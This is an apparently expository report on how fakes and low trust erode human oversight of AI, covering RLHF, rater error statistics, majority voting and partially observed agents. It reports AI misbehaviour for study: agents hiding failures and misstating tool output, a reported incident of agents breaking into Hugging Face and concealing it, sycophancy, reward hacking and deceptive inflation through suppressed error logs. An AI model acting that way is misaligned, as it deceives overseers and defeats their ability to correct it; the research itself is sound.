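# How a degraded information environment affects human oversight of AI systems

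## What human oversight of AI asks of the people who do it

Human oversight of AI means checking what AI systems produce and do, and correcting or stopping them when they go wrong. Some of it happens while a company is building a model, when paid workers compare the model's answers. Some happens during use, when someone approves a step proposed by an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps). The rest happens afterwards, when a regulator, a court or a reporter wants to know what went on. All of these people are *evaluators*, meaning anyone whose judgment of an AI system others act on.

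European law relies heavily on human overseers. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and its data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, notes that regulators do not accept a token review, and that the reviewer needs both the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. It adds that a law can give someone the power to intervene without making them able to tell when to use it.

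Evaluators need evidence to judge an AI system. They look things up, read logs, watch recordings and rely on what other people report. These sources, and the cues people use to judge them, make up the information environment. It degrades when fakes become common, when people can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, and when trust is low.

### Training from human feedback

Evaluators have their most direct influence on a model during training. In a game, the score measures how well a program played, but nobody can write a comparable formula for how helpful an answer is. A badly chosen formula can lead to reward hacking, in which the system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, avoids the need for such a formula by learning the reward from people's comparisons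 of outputs. The method took its present form for language models between 2017 and 2022.

The procedure starts with a model that its developer has already trained on examples of good answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a *rater*, someone the developer pays to score or compare outputs, picks the better one. Developers ask for a choice because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, people are inconsistent when they assign scores directly.

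Next the developer fits a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which answer a rater would choose. It gives each answer a number. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model: every answer has a hidden strength, and people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. In the notation of *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), the probability that a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$, given the prompt $x$, is

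$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. Two answers with equal rewards have even odds, and a gap of 1 gives the stronger answer a 73 per cent chance. Fitting runs the formula backwards: the developer adjusts $r$ until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as they can. Suppose seven raters in ten preferred the first answer. Taken alone, those ten choices put it about 0.85 ahead of the second. The figure carries no trace of why the seven chose as they did. They may have checked a claim and found it true, or they may have found it on a page that somebody made up.

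In the last step the model trains against the reward model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model towards whatever scores well. In standard notation, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty keeps the model from producing strange text that the reward model scores too highly. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers, refit the reward model and repeat the training.

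People take no part in that last step by design, because their time is expensive. A limited set of comparisons has to stand in for human judgment of every answer the model writes in training. Each comparison therefore affects the training on many answers, and a mistaken one can do widespread damage unless others cancel it out. Some later methods drop the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but they depend on raters just as much.

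The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, concludes that methods for making general-purpose models helpful and harmless still rely mainly on human feedback. It calls positive feedback a "flawed proxy" for good behaviour because human error and bias limit it. One of its examples is a question about whether to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin to a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls. Even an experienced doctor would need time to judge a model's answer, and a rater without medical training would have to look it up.

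Much of the work around training also relies on human judgments. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) observes that safety classifiers, benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) all assume that human judgments are valid when suitably combined. It also cites a review of the major RLHF papers, which found that most of their methods sections gave no figures on how much raters agreed.

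### Three kinds of evaluator and their evidence

A rater works from the prompt, the answers, the developer's instructions, prior knowledge and whatever a search turns up. Of these, the search results are the easiest for outsiders to influence. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in science, describes the case of "bixonimania", an apparently invented disease that first appeared in preprints under the name of a researcher who does not exist. Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT all repeated it, and so did human researchers who relied on AI output. A rater checking a model's answer about the disease could have found preprints and several chatbots that agreed, all based on the same fabrication. The case concerns researchers, so it shows only that raters could be misled in this way, though researchers presumably have more practice in checking sources than most raters do.

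Users and employees who approve an agent's work have different evidence to judge, most of it produced by the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what an approver would have to follow: the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it picks and their inputs, its exchanges with other components and the content it produces. All this arrives faster than anyone can read it, and it can be false. Agents sometimes misstate what a tool returned, give reasons that did not drive their actions, or write reports that conceal failures. Experienced developers nonetheless take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct once it passes its tests.

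Approvers also tire. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "oversight saturation" for the wider condition in which agents outpace human review. Fatigue would occur even if the logs were accurate, so it is a separate problem from bad evidence. But the two make each other worse, since a tired approver is less likely to open the file and check the agent's report against it.

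Auditors, courts, regulators and journalists examine AI systems from outside, often after the event. They depend on documents, logs, test results, recordings and testimony, much of which belongs to the company under investigation. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, is a typical case. It compares Anthropic's system card, a technical report on how the developer built and tested the models, with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and checkable the cards are, and did not set out to test the models. Bengio and colleagues find that policymakers also have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems. Even honestly reported test results can mislead, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and so may behave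 differently in each.

The system under investigation may also interfere with the record. *Traditional Safety Measures are 'Unraveling' as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (Wright, 2026) reports on a brief from the United Nations' scientific panel on AI about a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents reportedly set themselves dangerous sub-goals and tried to hide what they had done. Investigators of such an event cannot assume that the surviving logs are complete.

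These groups overlap. A user whose approvals and ratings become training data is also a rater, perhaps without thinking of it that way. Mitchell and colleagues see a feedback loop in which poor oversight during use affects how the next model is trained.

### What AI raters have taken over

Language models now do some of the rating that people used to do. Developers give a model a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and the model judges answers against it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that this has extended reward-based training to fields where no program can check an answer. In a related method, Constitutional AI, people write the principles and the model uses them to improve itself.

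*RSI Arena* (2026) takes the division of labour further by having AI agents train their own models while people vote on pairs of answers. In the second stage of the experiment, each agent received the questions, answers and votes from between 213 and 276 of these contests, and had 72 hours and 500 hours of processor time to improve its model. This takes very little human labour, but those few hundred votes are each agent's only direct record of what people thought of its model.

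Commercial developers still employ people too. According to the entry *Anthropic* in an online digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, crowd workers choose between outputs, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. The system card for the later Claude Opus 5 also has a section on crowd workers. Researchers are also studying *scalable oversight*, methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge unaided, often with another AI's help. Bengio and colleagues think the AI-assisted methods have limited reliability so far, and say that outsiders do not know how much developers use them to train the most advanced models.

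Oversight that uses AI raters still depends on the information environment. A rater that searches the web reads the same pages as a person, and false pages can mislead it, as they misled the chatbots that repeated the invented disease. People also need evidence to write the rubric and to decide whether the AI rater is any good.

### The argument and its proponents

Several recent papers support parts of a single line of reasoning:

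1. Oversight of AI depends on evaluators' judgments.
2. These judgments depend on evidence from outside the system they judge.
3. That evidence is getting harder to assess.
4. The resulting errors are large enough, or systematic enough, to matter.
5. Existing institutions and tools do not correct them.

If all five hold, oversight gets worse as the information environment does, even where the models and the rules stay the same.

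The training procedure and the legal rules support the first premise fairly well, although AI raters narrow its scope. The second is less straightforward because approvers often judge an agent only on its own account. The premise still holds in the sense that such a judgment is hardly a check. To find out whether a report is true, the approver needs a file, a test or a record that the agent did not write.

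*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with thirty authors, states the worry most broadly. It defines epistemic risks as risks to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep its information environment healthy, and it stresses three mechanisms. The first is persuasion and manipulation, which includes both deliberate misuse and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The second is cognitive offloading, where people hand their thinking to AI and may lose the ability to do it themselves. The third is feedback loops among people and AI systems, which narrow the range of ideas both draw on. Yang and colleagues expect these mechanisms to amplify one another, and they conclude that humanity's ability to manage risks, including those from AI, may depend on how well its institutions hold up.

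These mechanisms affect some of the five premises more than others. Feedback loops relate most closely to the third, because two sources that agree are weaker evidence when both have copied from the same model. Offloading impairs the evaluator's judgment without changing the evidence. None of the three headings specifically covers forged recordings or false claims that genuine recordings are forged. The paper is about society at large, so applying its conclusions to raters and auditors requires inference. It also argues that AI could greatly improve how people form beliefs, though not by default.

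*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers should care about these dynamics because they weaken the institutions that safety governance relies on. Two of the paper's seven failure modes matter most here. In an "epistemic flood", plausible content takes far less effort to produce than to verify or correct, which supports the third premise. Under "unauditable authority", opacity, the number of decisions and barriers to access together overwhelm the existing means of oversight, which supports the fifth premise.

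Evidence can also lose its value without any forgery. Officials who read public comments on a proposed rule have long taken fluent, well-organised writing as a rough sign that the writer knew and cared about the matter. Once AI helps everyone to write, fluent writing is no longer a sign of either, even if every comment is from a verified person. An auditor who takes a polished incident report as a sign of a careful investigation could make the same mistake.

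Singh makes a related point in *Epistemic Destabilization*, arguing that AI generates claims faster than peer review and expert validation can assess them. Marchal and colleagues warn that critical human review of AI agents may become obsolete. The agreement is less independent than it appears from the number of papers, because Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and co-authored both the Yang and the Guzman Piedrahita papers. Most of this work identifies mechanisms but does not measure how many more mistakes evaluators make when their sources get worse, and the fourth premise depends on that measurement.

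Institutions have taken at least some steps on the fifth premise. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers serious incident reporting, and a California law, SB 53, sets transparency requirements for incident reporting. Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to assess what such rules achieve.

The main reason to doubt the whole argument is that most studies of fakes and trust tested ordinary people reading news, who had little at stake and little reason to check. A trained evaluator might catch what a news reader misses, because they may have hours or months, specialist tools and colleagues to consult. A court can also compel documents and question witnesses.

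There is some evidence that training and access are not enough. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator studies of professional pilots working with automated systems that sometimes failed. Error rates were around 55 per cent in scenarios where the pilots could have checked the information needed to catch the fault. Mitchell and colleagues report that expert users of AI also over-rely on it, particularly just outside their speciality, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. But these findings are about excessive trust in a machine, and do not show how well a professional detects a forged document or how readily one rejects a genuine one.

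Of the three kinds of evaluator, the doubt is also strongest for courts and auditors, who can ask for originals and take their time. A crowd worker with a queue of comparisons to get through is much closer to the news reader's position, and the reward model is trained on the crowd worker's choices.

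## How evaluator reliability is measured and what errors do to training

Whether a worse information environment damages oversight depends partly on the kind of mistake it causes. One evaluator may lose the ability to tell a forged log from a genuine one, while another keeps that ability but starts to distrust everything. Both make more mistakes than before, but the two problems need different remedies and do different harm when a developer trains a model on the evaluators' judgments.

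### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory measures each problem separately. It began in the psychology of perception, and researchers now also use it to study fake news and cancer referrals. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* sets out the common version for doctors deciding which patients to send to a specialist. When the theory is applied to evidence, every item looks suspect to the evaluator to some degree, with one bell curve showing how suspect genuine items look and another showing the same for false items. False items look more suspect on average, but the curves overlap because some genuine items look odd and some forgeries look fine. The evaluator has to choose a threshold and call everything above it false. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also rejects more genuine items.

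Let $H$ be the share of false items that an evaluator calls false, and $F$ the share of true items that the same evaluator calls false. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$, $z(0.8)\approx 0.84$ and $z(0.2)\approx -0.84$. *Sensitivity*, $d'$, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and it is zero for someone who guesses. The *criterion*, $c$, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative $c$ means that the evaluator leans toward calling items false. The meaning of the sign varies between studies because some, including *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, treat true items as the target, which reverses $c$ and leaves $d'$ unchanged.

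Suppose an evaluator starts with $H$ at 80 per cent and $F$ at 20 per cent, and conditions then get worse. The evaluator might become confused or might become suspicious:

| Evaluator | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ | Accuracy if half the items are false | Accuracy if 5% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Confused | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
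| Suspicious | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 | 75% | 61.5% |

The confused evaluator has lost about 70 per cent of the baseline sensitivity. The suspicious evaluator has lost about a tenth, and has mostly changed the threshold for calling something fake. Yet the two have nearly the same accuracy where fakes are rare, so an employer who tracked only accuracy would see no difference between them. Even someone who accepted everything would score 95 per cent in the last column while catching no fakes.

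The distinction also matters for training people. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a reanalysis in which a game about fake news mostly made players more likely to call items false, without making them better at telling false items from true ones.

*Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* found that participants identified 79.2 per cent of false news items but accepted only 47.2 per cent of true ones. It reports a $d'$ of 0.33 and a $c$ of −0.23, which indicate a bias towards judging items false and very little ability to tell false items from true ones. I would not rely on the exact values, because each person judged only six items, two of them false, and putting the average shares into the formula gives a $d'$ of about 0.74.

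### How often a flag is right

The worth of a verdict also depends on how common fakes are. If a share $s$ of items is false, the chance that a flagged item really is false is

$$\frac{Hs}{Hs + F(1-s)}$$

If 5 per cent of 1,000 items are false, the baseline evaluator flags 40 of the 50 fakes and 190 of the 950 genuine items, so only about 17 per cent of the 230 flags are correct. When 20 per cent of the items are false, half the flags are correct, and when 50 per cent are false, 80 per cent of the flags are correct. The suspicious evaluator has a smaller share of correct flags at each of these levels, with only 11 per cent correct when 5 per cent of the items are false.

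Acceptances, by contrast, become less reliable as fakes become more common, even if the evaluator's skill stays the same. The share of items accepted by the baseline evaluator that are fake rises from about one in 77 when fakes make up 5 per cent of all items to one in five when they make up half.

More suspicion can therefore be the correct response to more fakes. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the line that minimises mistakes satisfies $d'c = \ln\frac{1-s}{s}$. The suspicious evaluator's line would be the right one if about 69 per cent of items were false. Below that share, the evaluator rejects too much genuine evidence for the number of extra fakes it catches.

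### Random errors in training data

When a developer trains a model on evaluators' verdicts, the pattern of the mistakes matters as well as their number. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on imperfect automatic checkers, calls an error random if its likelihood depends only on whether the answer is correct, and not on anything else about the question or answer. A systematic error depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to produce that property and collect unearned rewards, but it cannot learn to produce random errors.

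Suppose a share $p$ of raters would prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one, and that each recorded choice flips with probability $e$, whatever the answers contain. The recorded preference is

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $p=0.8$ and $e=0.2$, this gives $0.64+0.04=0.68$. The accurate answer is still preferred more often for any $e$ below one half. At one half, both answers are equally likely to be preferred, and above it the order reverses.

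Under the Bradley-Terry model, the weaker signal shrinks the accurate answer's lead in reward from 1.39 to 0.75, and a developer needs roughly three times as many comparisons to establish that lead with the same confidence. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also counts for more relative to the smaller rewards, so training changes the model less.

A developer who knows the error rate $e$ can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for methods that train directly on comparisons. The correction subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels and divides by $1-2e$, so it fails when $e$ is one half. The guide puts most real annotation noise between 5 and 20 per cent.

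In experiments, models have generally tolerated this sort of noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models scored 80.4 per cent on a standard benchmark with a quarter of their training labels randomised, 75.7 per cent with half randomised, and 53.2 per cent, close to chance, with all of them randomised. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied how often a checker wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected programs. Raising both rates from 5 to 30 per cent lowered the best test score only from 0.892 to 0.869, though each figure comes from a single random seed.

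Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain this tolerance in the case where a checker marks each answer right or wrong during training. In their model, the outcome depends on the share of correct answers that the checker rewards minus the share of incorrect ones it rewards. For an evaluator who rewards whatever they do not call false, that difference equals $H-F$. If it is above zero, incorrect answers die out, and the checker's errors mainly affect how long this takes. If it is below zero, training makes the model worse.

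The baseline evaluator has an $H-F$ of 0.6, the suspicious one 0.5 and the confused one 0.2. Rad and colleagues give a rough rule that halving this difference doubles the training needed. Training with the suspicious evaluator would therefore take about twice as many steps as with a perfect one, and training with the confused evaluator about five times as many. The theory predicts that lost sensitivity slows training far more than added suspicion does, but it assumes that the errors are random.

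### Systematic errors

The errors could instead be concentrated on certain questions, with $p$ still at 0.8 and the overall error rate still at 0.2. Suppose that on a fifth of the questions a convincing false page comes first in the search results and reverses the choices raters would otherwise have made. Raters then favour the accurate answer only 20 per cent of the time on those questions, and still 80 per cent of the time on the rest. Averaged over all the questions, they choose the accurate answer 68 per cent of the time, the same as with random flips.

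The average hides a difference between random flips and the false page. The reward model scores the accurate answer higher on every question with random flips, but with the false page it scores the inaccurate answer higher on a fifth of them, by the same margin of 1.39 that favors the accurate answer on the rest. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions only increases the reward model's confidence in the wrong preference.

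Systematic errors do damage when they favour one kind of answer over another, but some are harmless. A rater who marks every answer one point too low leaves the order intact, and a uniform shift in ratings barely harmed the reward models in *Beyond Binary Preferences*.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested several such errors by training two small models on decimal sums with a deliberately corrupted checker. Moderate random noise only delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also only delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers did lasting harm. When the checker passed answers that were only close, it was soon passing almost everything, and the models stopped improving at a lower level than they reached with a perfect checker.

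A checker that accepted any answer containing the keyword "Certainly" also led to a plateau. When the keyword was "python", the models began writing imitation code that ended in an arbitrary number, and their true performance fell almost to zero. Performance could collapse even when the checker very rarely accepted wrong answers at the start, so the initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly.

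A rater who trusts a false page will wrongly accept answers that repeat it, while one who dismisses genuine evidence will wrongly reject correct answers. If Egashira and colleagues' results carry over, misplaced trust is the more dangerous error. They may well not carry over, because decimal sums with planted triggers are very different from people researching factual questions.

Naturally occurring errors may also be milder than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied incorrect solutions that an existing set of programming tests accepted, and found that training did not amplify these errors on average in any of three model families. In one run, though, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to code with real bugs, which clustered on predictable tasks.

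In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace how a bias in human raters passes into a model. For questions in which the user expresses a false belief, they compare answers that agree with the user against answers that correct the mistake. They take the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in each pair, then average over the pairs. If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and data are unlimited, a positive average means that agreeing answers earn more reward on average. Even light training to increase that reward then makes the model agree more often.

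Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score 128 answers to each question, 64 that agreed with the user's misconception and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidate answers made agreement more frequent on those questions and less frequent on the rest. One possible cause they discuss is that the rater shares the user's misconception. This could happen if both had read the same false page, though they did not test that.

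Cleaning the data afterwards corrects only some errors. The algorithm in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reversed between 27 and 85 per cent of flipped labels in simulations where the true preference was clear-cut, but no method could reverse flips where the choice was close. Real errors tend to occur in the harder cases. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement than simple ones.

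### Why more raters may not help

An obvious safeguard is to ask several raters and go with the majority. If five raters each judge correctly 75 per cent of the time, and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least three are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.75^k\,0.25^{5-k} \approx 0.90$$

Eleven such raters reach 97 per cent, and a large enough panel comes as close to 100 per cent as anyone likes.

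Suppose instead that all the raters believe the same false source on a tenth of the items and judge the rest as before. A panel of five is now right on about 81 per cent of all items, a panel of eleven on about 87 per cent, and no panel can exceed 90 per cent.

Measuring agreement doesn't reveal these errors either, because the raters all agree on the items where they believed the false source. In this example, nearly a third of the five-rater panel's unanimous verdicts are wrong. A developer who kept only the unanimous items because they seemed safest would raise the share of items affected by the false source from a tenth to about a third.

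According to *Odds Law* (2026), as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which the typical voter is more likely wrong than right. Shared influences that never push voters below even odds only slow the majority's approach to the truth. The paper also calculates how many independent voters would produce a vote share that varies as much as a correlated group's. For $n$ voters with correlation $\gamma$, the number is $n/(1+(n-1)\gamma)$, which can never exceed $1/\gamma$. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones by this measure. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) had reached the same limit for combinations of computer classifiers.

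Raters can make the same errors for reasons other than false sources. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, and that checking whether raters agree would not remove the bias. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that evaluators usually begin with beliefs about the likely answer, and people often share such beliefs.

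Replacing people with AI raters does not restore independence between raters' errors. When the models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model chose the right answer. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured error correlations between open-weight models from different families. It calculates that if each model is right 80 per cent of the time, an infinitely large committee would still have between 21 and 90 per cent of a single model's error rate.

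### Raters who see only part of what happened

A false web page misleads raters independently of the model they are judging, but an agent's own actions affect what appears in its log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches an agent when evaluators see only part of what it did.

In their model, the agent knows the full state of its environment at every step. The evaluator sees only observations, such as lines in a log, and several different courses of events can produce the same ones. From what they see, evaluators form a belief about what happened, expressed as probabilities. They then compare two logs by the value they expect each course of events to have, with the usual noise in their choices. A standard reward model takes these choices as judgments of what really happened. With enough data it learns

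$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s}\,' \sim B(\cdot \mid \vec{O}(\vec{s}))}\,[\,G(\vec{s}\,')\,]$$

where $\vec{s}$ is the actual course of events, $\vec{O}(\vec{s})$ the log it leaves, $B$ the evaluator's belief and $G$ the true value. Training therefore favours whatever looks best on average to someone reading the logs.

Lang and colleagues define two failures, both measured against the truly best behaviour. An agent shows *deceptive inflation* if evaluators overestimate its results by more on average and its behaviour looks better to them. It shows *overjustification* if evaluators underestimate its results by less on average, but the results are worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Their main theorem shows that the trained agent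 must have at least one of these failures when the behaviour that looks best is not truly best and the truly best behaviour does not look best.

The main example is an agent installing software. It first installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages while installing CUDA, and a failure hidden this way subtracts a further $r$ points, because the user dislikes concealment. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver.

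Let $p_H$ be the probability that an evaluator who sees this silent log assigns to a hidden failure. To that evaluator the log is worth $1 - p_H(5+r)$. A visible failure is worth $1-5=-4$. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than admitting it whenever

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r=1$, hiding errors earns the agent a higher rating unless the evaluator is more than 83 per cent sure that a lack of error messages conceals a failure. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and the evaluator puts $p_H$ at 0.5. Installing with normal logs is worth 3.5 points on average, and the evaluator estimates this correctly. Installing with errors suppressed is worth 3 points, but the evaluator estimates 4.5, so the agent learns to suppress them. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5 points.

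Greater suspicion would solve the problem here, but it can create another. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten and the evaluator puts $p_H$ at 0.9. The best choice is to stop after installing the driver, which earns 1 point, but this evaluator values the silent log at −4.4. Attempting the installation with full logs is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. The agent therefore learns overjustification, attempting something that will probably fail just to show that it is hiding nothing. When the chance of success is above zero but below a third, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the best behaviour, because suppressing errors always looks better than stopping.

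In a companion example, a successful installation is silent, and an evaluator who readily takes silence for success teaches the agent to skip the installation. Simulations with an artificial evaluator matched the predicted thresholds exactly in the CUDA example and with four exceptions in the companion example.

The model makes several simplifying assumptions, some of which favor evaluators. It assumes that evaluators have fixed values and can calculate expected value over every possible course of events, which Lang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that each state always produces the same observation. The model also leaves out agents that report directly on their own work, although approvers rely heavily on such reports. The problem would disappear if evaluators knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly from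 that knowledge.

A developer could try to account for what evaluators cannot see. When Lang and colleagues built the artificial evaluator's exact beliefs into the training, the agent found the best behaviour in three of four test cases where standard RLHF had failed. They attributed one of those successes to luck. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback can distinguish the value of these two behaviours. Small mistakes about evaluators' beliefs do limited damage, but only where the feedback leaves no such ambiguity.

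Specifying a real person's beliefs about every possible course of events is impractical, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, represent beliefs about a smaller set of features that evaluators care about. They describe an early case in which people watching video of a simulated robot hand thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A developer who knew of the mistake could treat the evaluators' approval as approval of grasping, since that is what they thought they saw. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating plausible consequences of the AI's behaviour and asking evaluators for feedback after showing them those consequences. In its theory, the error in comparing two behaviours shrinks exponentially as evaluators see further ahead.

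Tests with people agree with the theory. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave participants between about 3 and 10 minutes to judge each answer. After RLHF, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. Participants' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on questions about long texts and 18.3 per cent on programming problems. The lack of time had much the same effect as not seeing part of the log.

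Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, had a language model read the full record of what an agent did and look for deception. A separate verifier checked each accusation before the agent lost any reward. In role-playing, search and shopping tasks, this reduced deception more than the strongest competing methods did, even when the monitor was less capable than the agent. Their guarantee of honest behaviour holds even if the verifier makes some errors, as long as those errors never make a false accusation score better than a sound one and the penalties still outweigh the gains from deception. It also assumes that the record is genuine.

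## How well raters judge AI answers they can research

Raters can often research an AI answer before they judge it, but how much this helps depends partly on what they look for. One respondent to a survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) described searching Google for reputable sources that "echo what AI is saying". Such a search can also turn up support for a wrong answer, especially when it contains many true statements.

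Two sets of experiments closely resemble the work of paid raters. People spent about 20 minutes researching each answer in one set and a few minutes checking a single sentence in the other.

### Twenty minutes of research per answer

In the second study of *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to judge AI answers to 48 hard questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, one of them correct. The researchers reworded the law and surgery questions so that nobody could find the originals by pasting the new wording into a search engine.

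Participants gave three estimates of the probability that each option was correct. They made the first before seeing any help and the second after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning. They knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", but did not know exactly how often. They made the third after researching the question online for about 20 minutes, recording their screens and avoiding chatbots. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75 per cent.

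After their research, participants were right about 74 per cent of the time. Someone who accepted every AI answer without reading it would have scored 75 per cent. About half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, and they scored 73 per cent. Specialists reviewed these suggestions for the twelve questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged that only about 40 per cent were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

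Participants' research roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct option, compared with their estimates just after reading the AI's answer. But it also made them more confident in the AI's answer when that answer was wrong. This happened even with the last 39 participants, who earned an extra $15 for almost every question they got right.

Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73 per cent, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, while two others scored 50 and 58 per cent. Seeing the AI's answer may have moved both strong and weak researchers' scores closer to the AI's own accuracy. This is tentative, because the group had only ten people and the researchers did not assign them at random. If it is right, raters who see the same AI answer will tend to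 share its errors, and a majority vote will not remove them.

### Confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence in wrong answers to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek, favour and remember information that fits one's existing beliefs. Participants knew the AI was usually right, so they had reason to believe it from the start. The researchers suspect that participants then grew more confident whenever they found support for any of its claims, even claims irrelevant to the choice.

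One of the Lojban questions shows how this could happen. It asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4's answer explained the opening words, then compared the two verbs. Both options began with the same words, so looking those words up didn't help a participant choose between them. But finding that GPT-4 was right about them could still make it seem reliable.

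Growing more confident in a wrong answer is not always a sign of bias, because anyone can be unlucky in what they find. But there is a limit to how often bad luck can explain it. Evidence $E$ should change the log odds that an answer is right by $\ln\frac{P(E\mid\text{right})}{P(E\mid\text{wrong})}$. Averaged over everything a person might find when the answer is in fact wrong, this change cannot be positive:

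$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(E\mid\text{right})}{P(E\mid\text{wrong})}\ \Big|\ \text{wrong}\right]\le 0$$

People who weigh evidence correctly should, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers when they research them, but the participants became more confident. Either they gave too much weight to supporting evidence, which would fit confirmation bias, or the pages they found were more misleading than they allowed for, which would fit a poor information environment. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. All the participants also saw the same twelve wrong answers, so a few questions with unusually misleading search results could have affected everyone.

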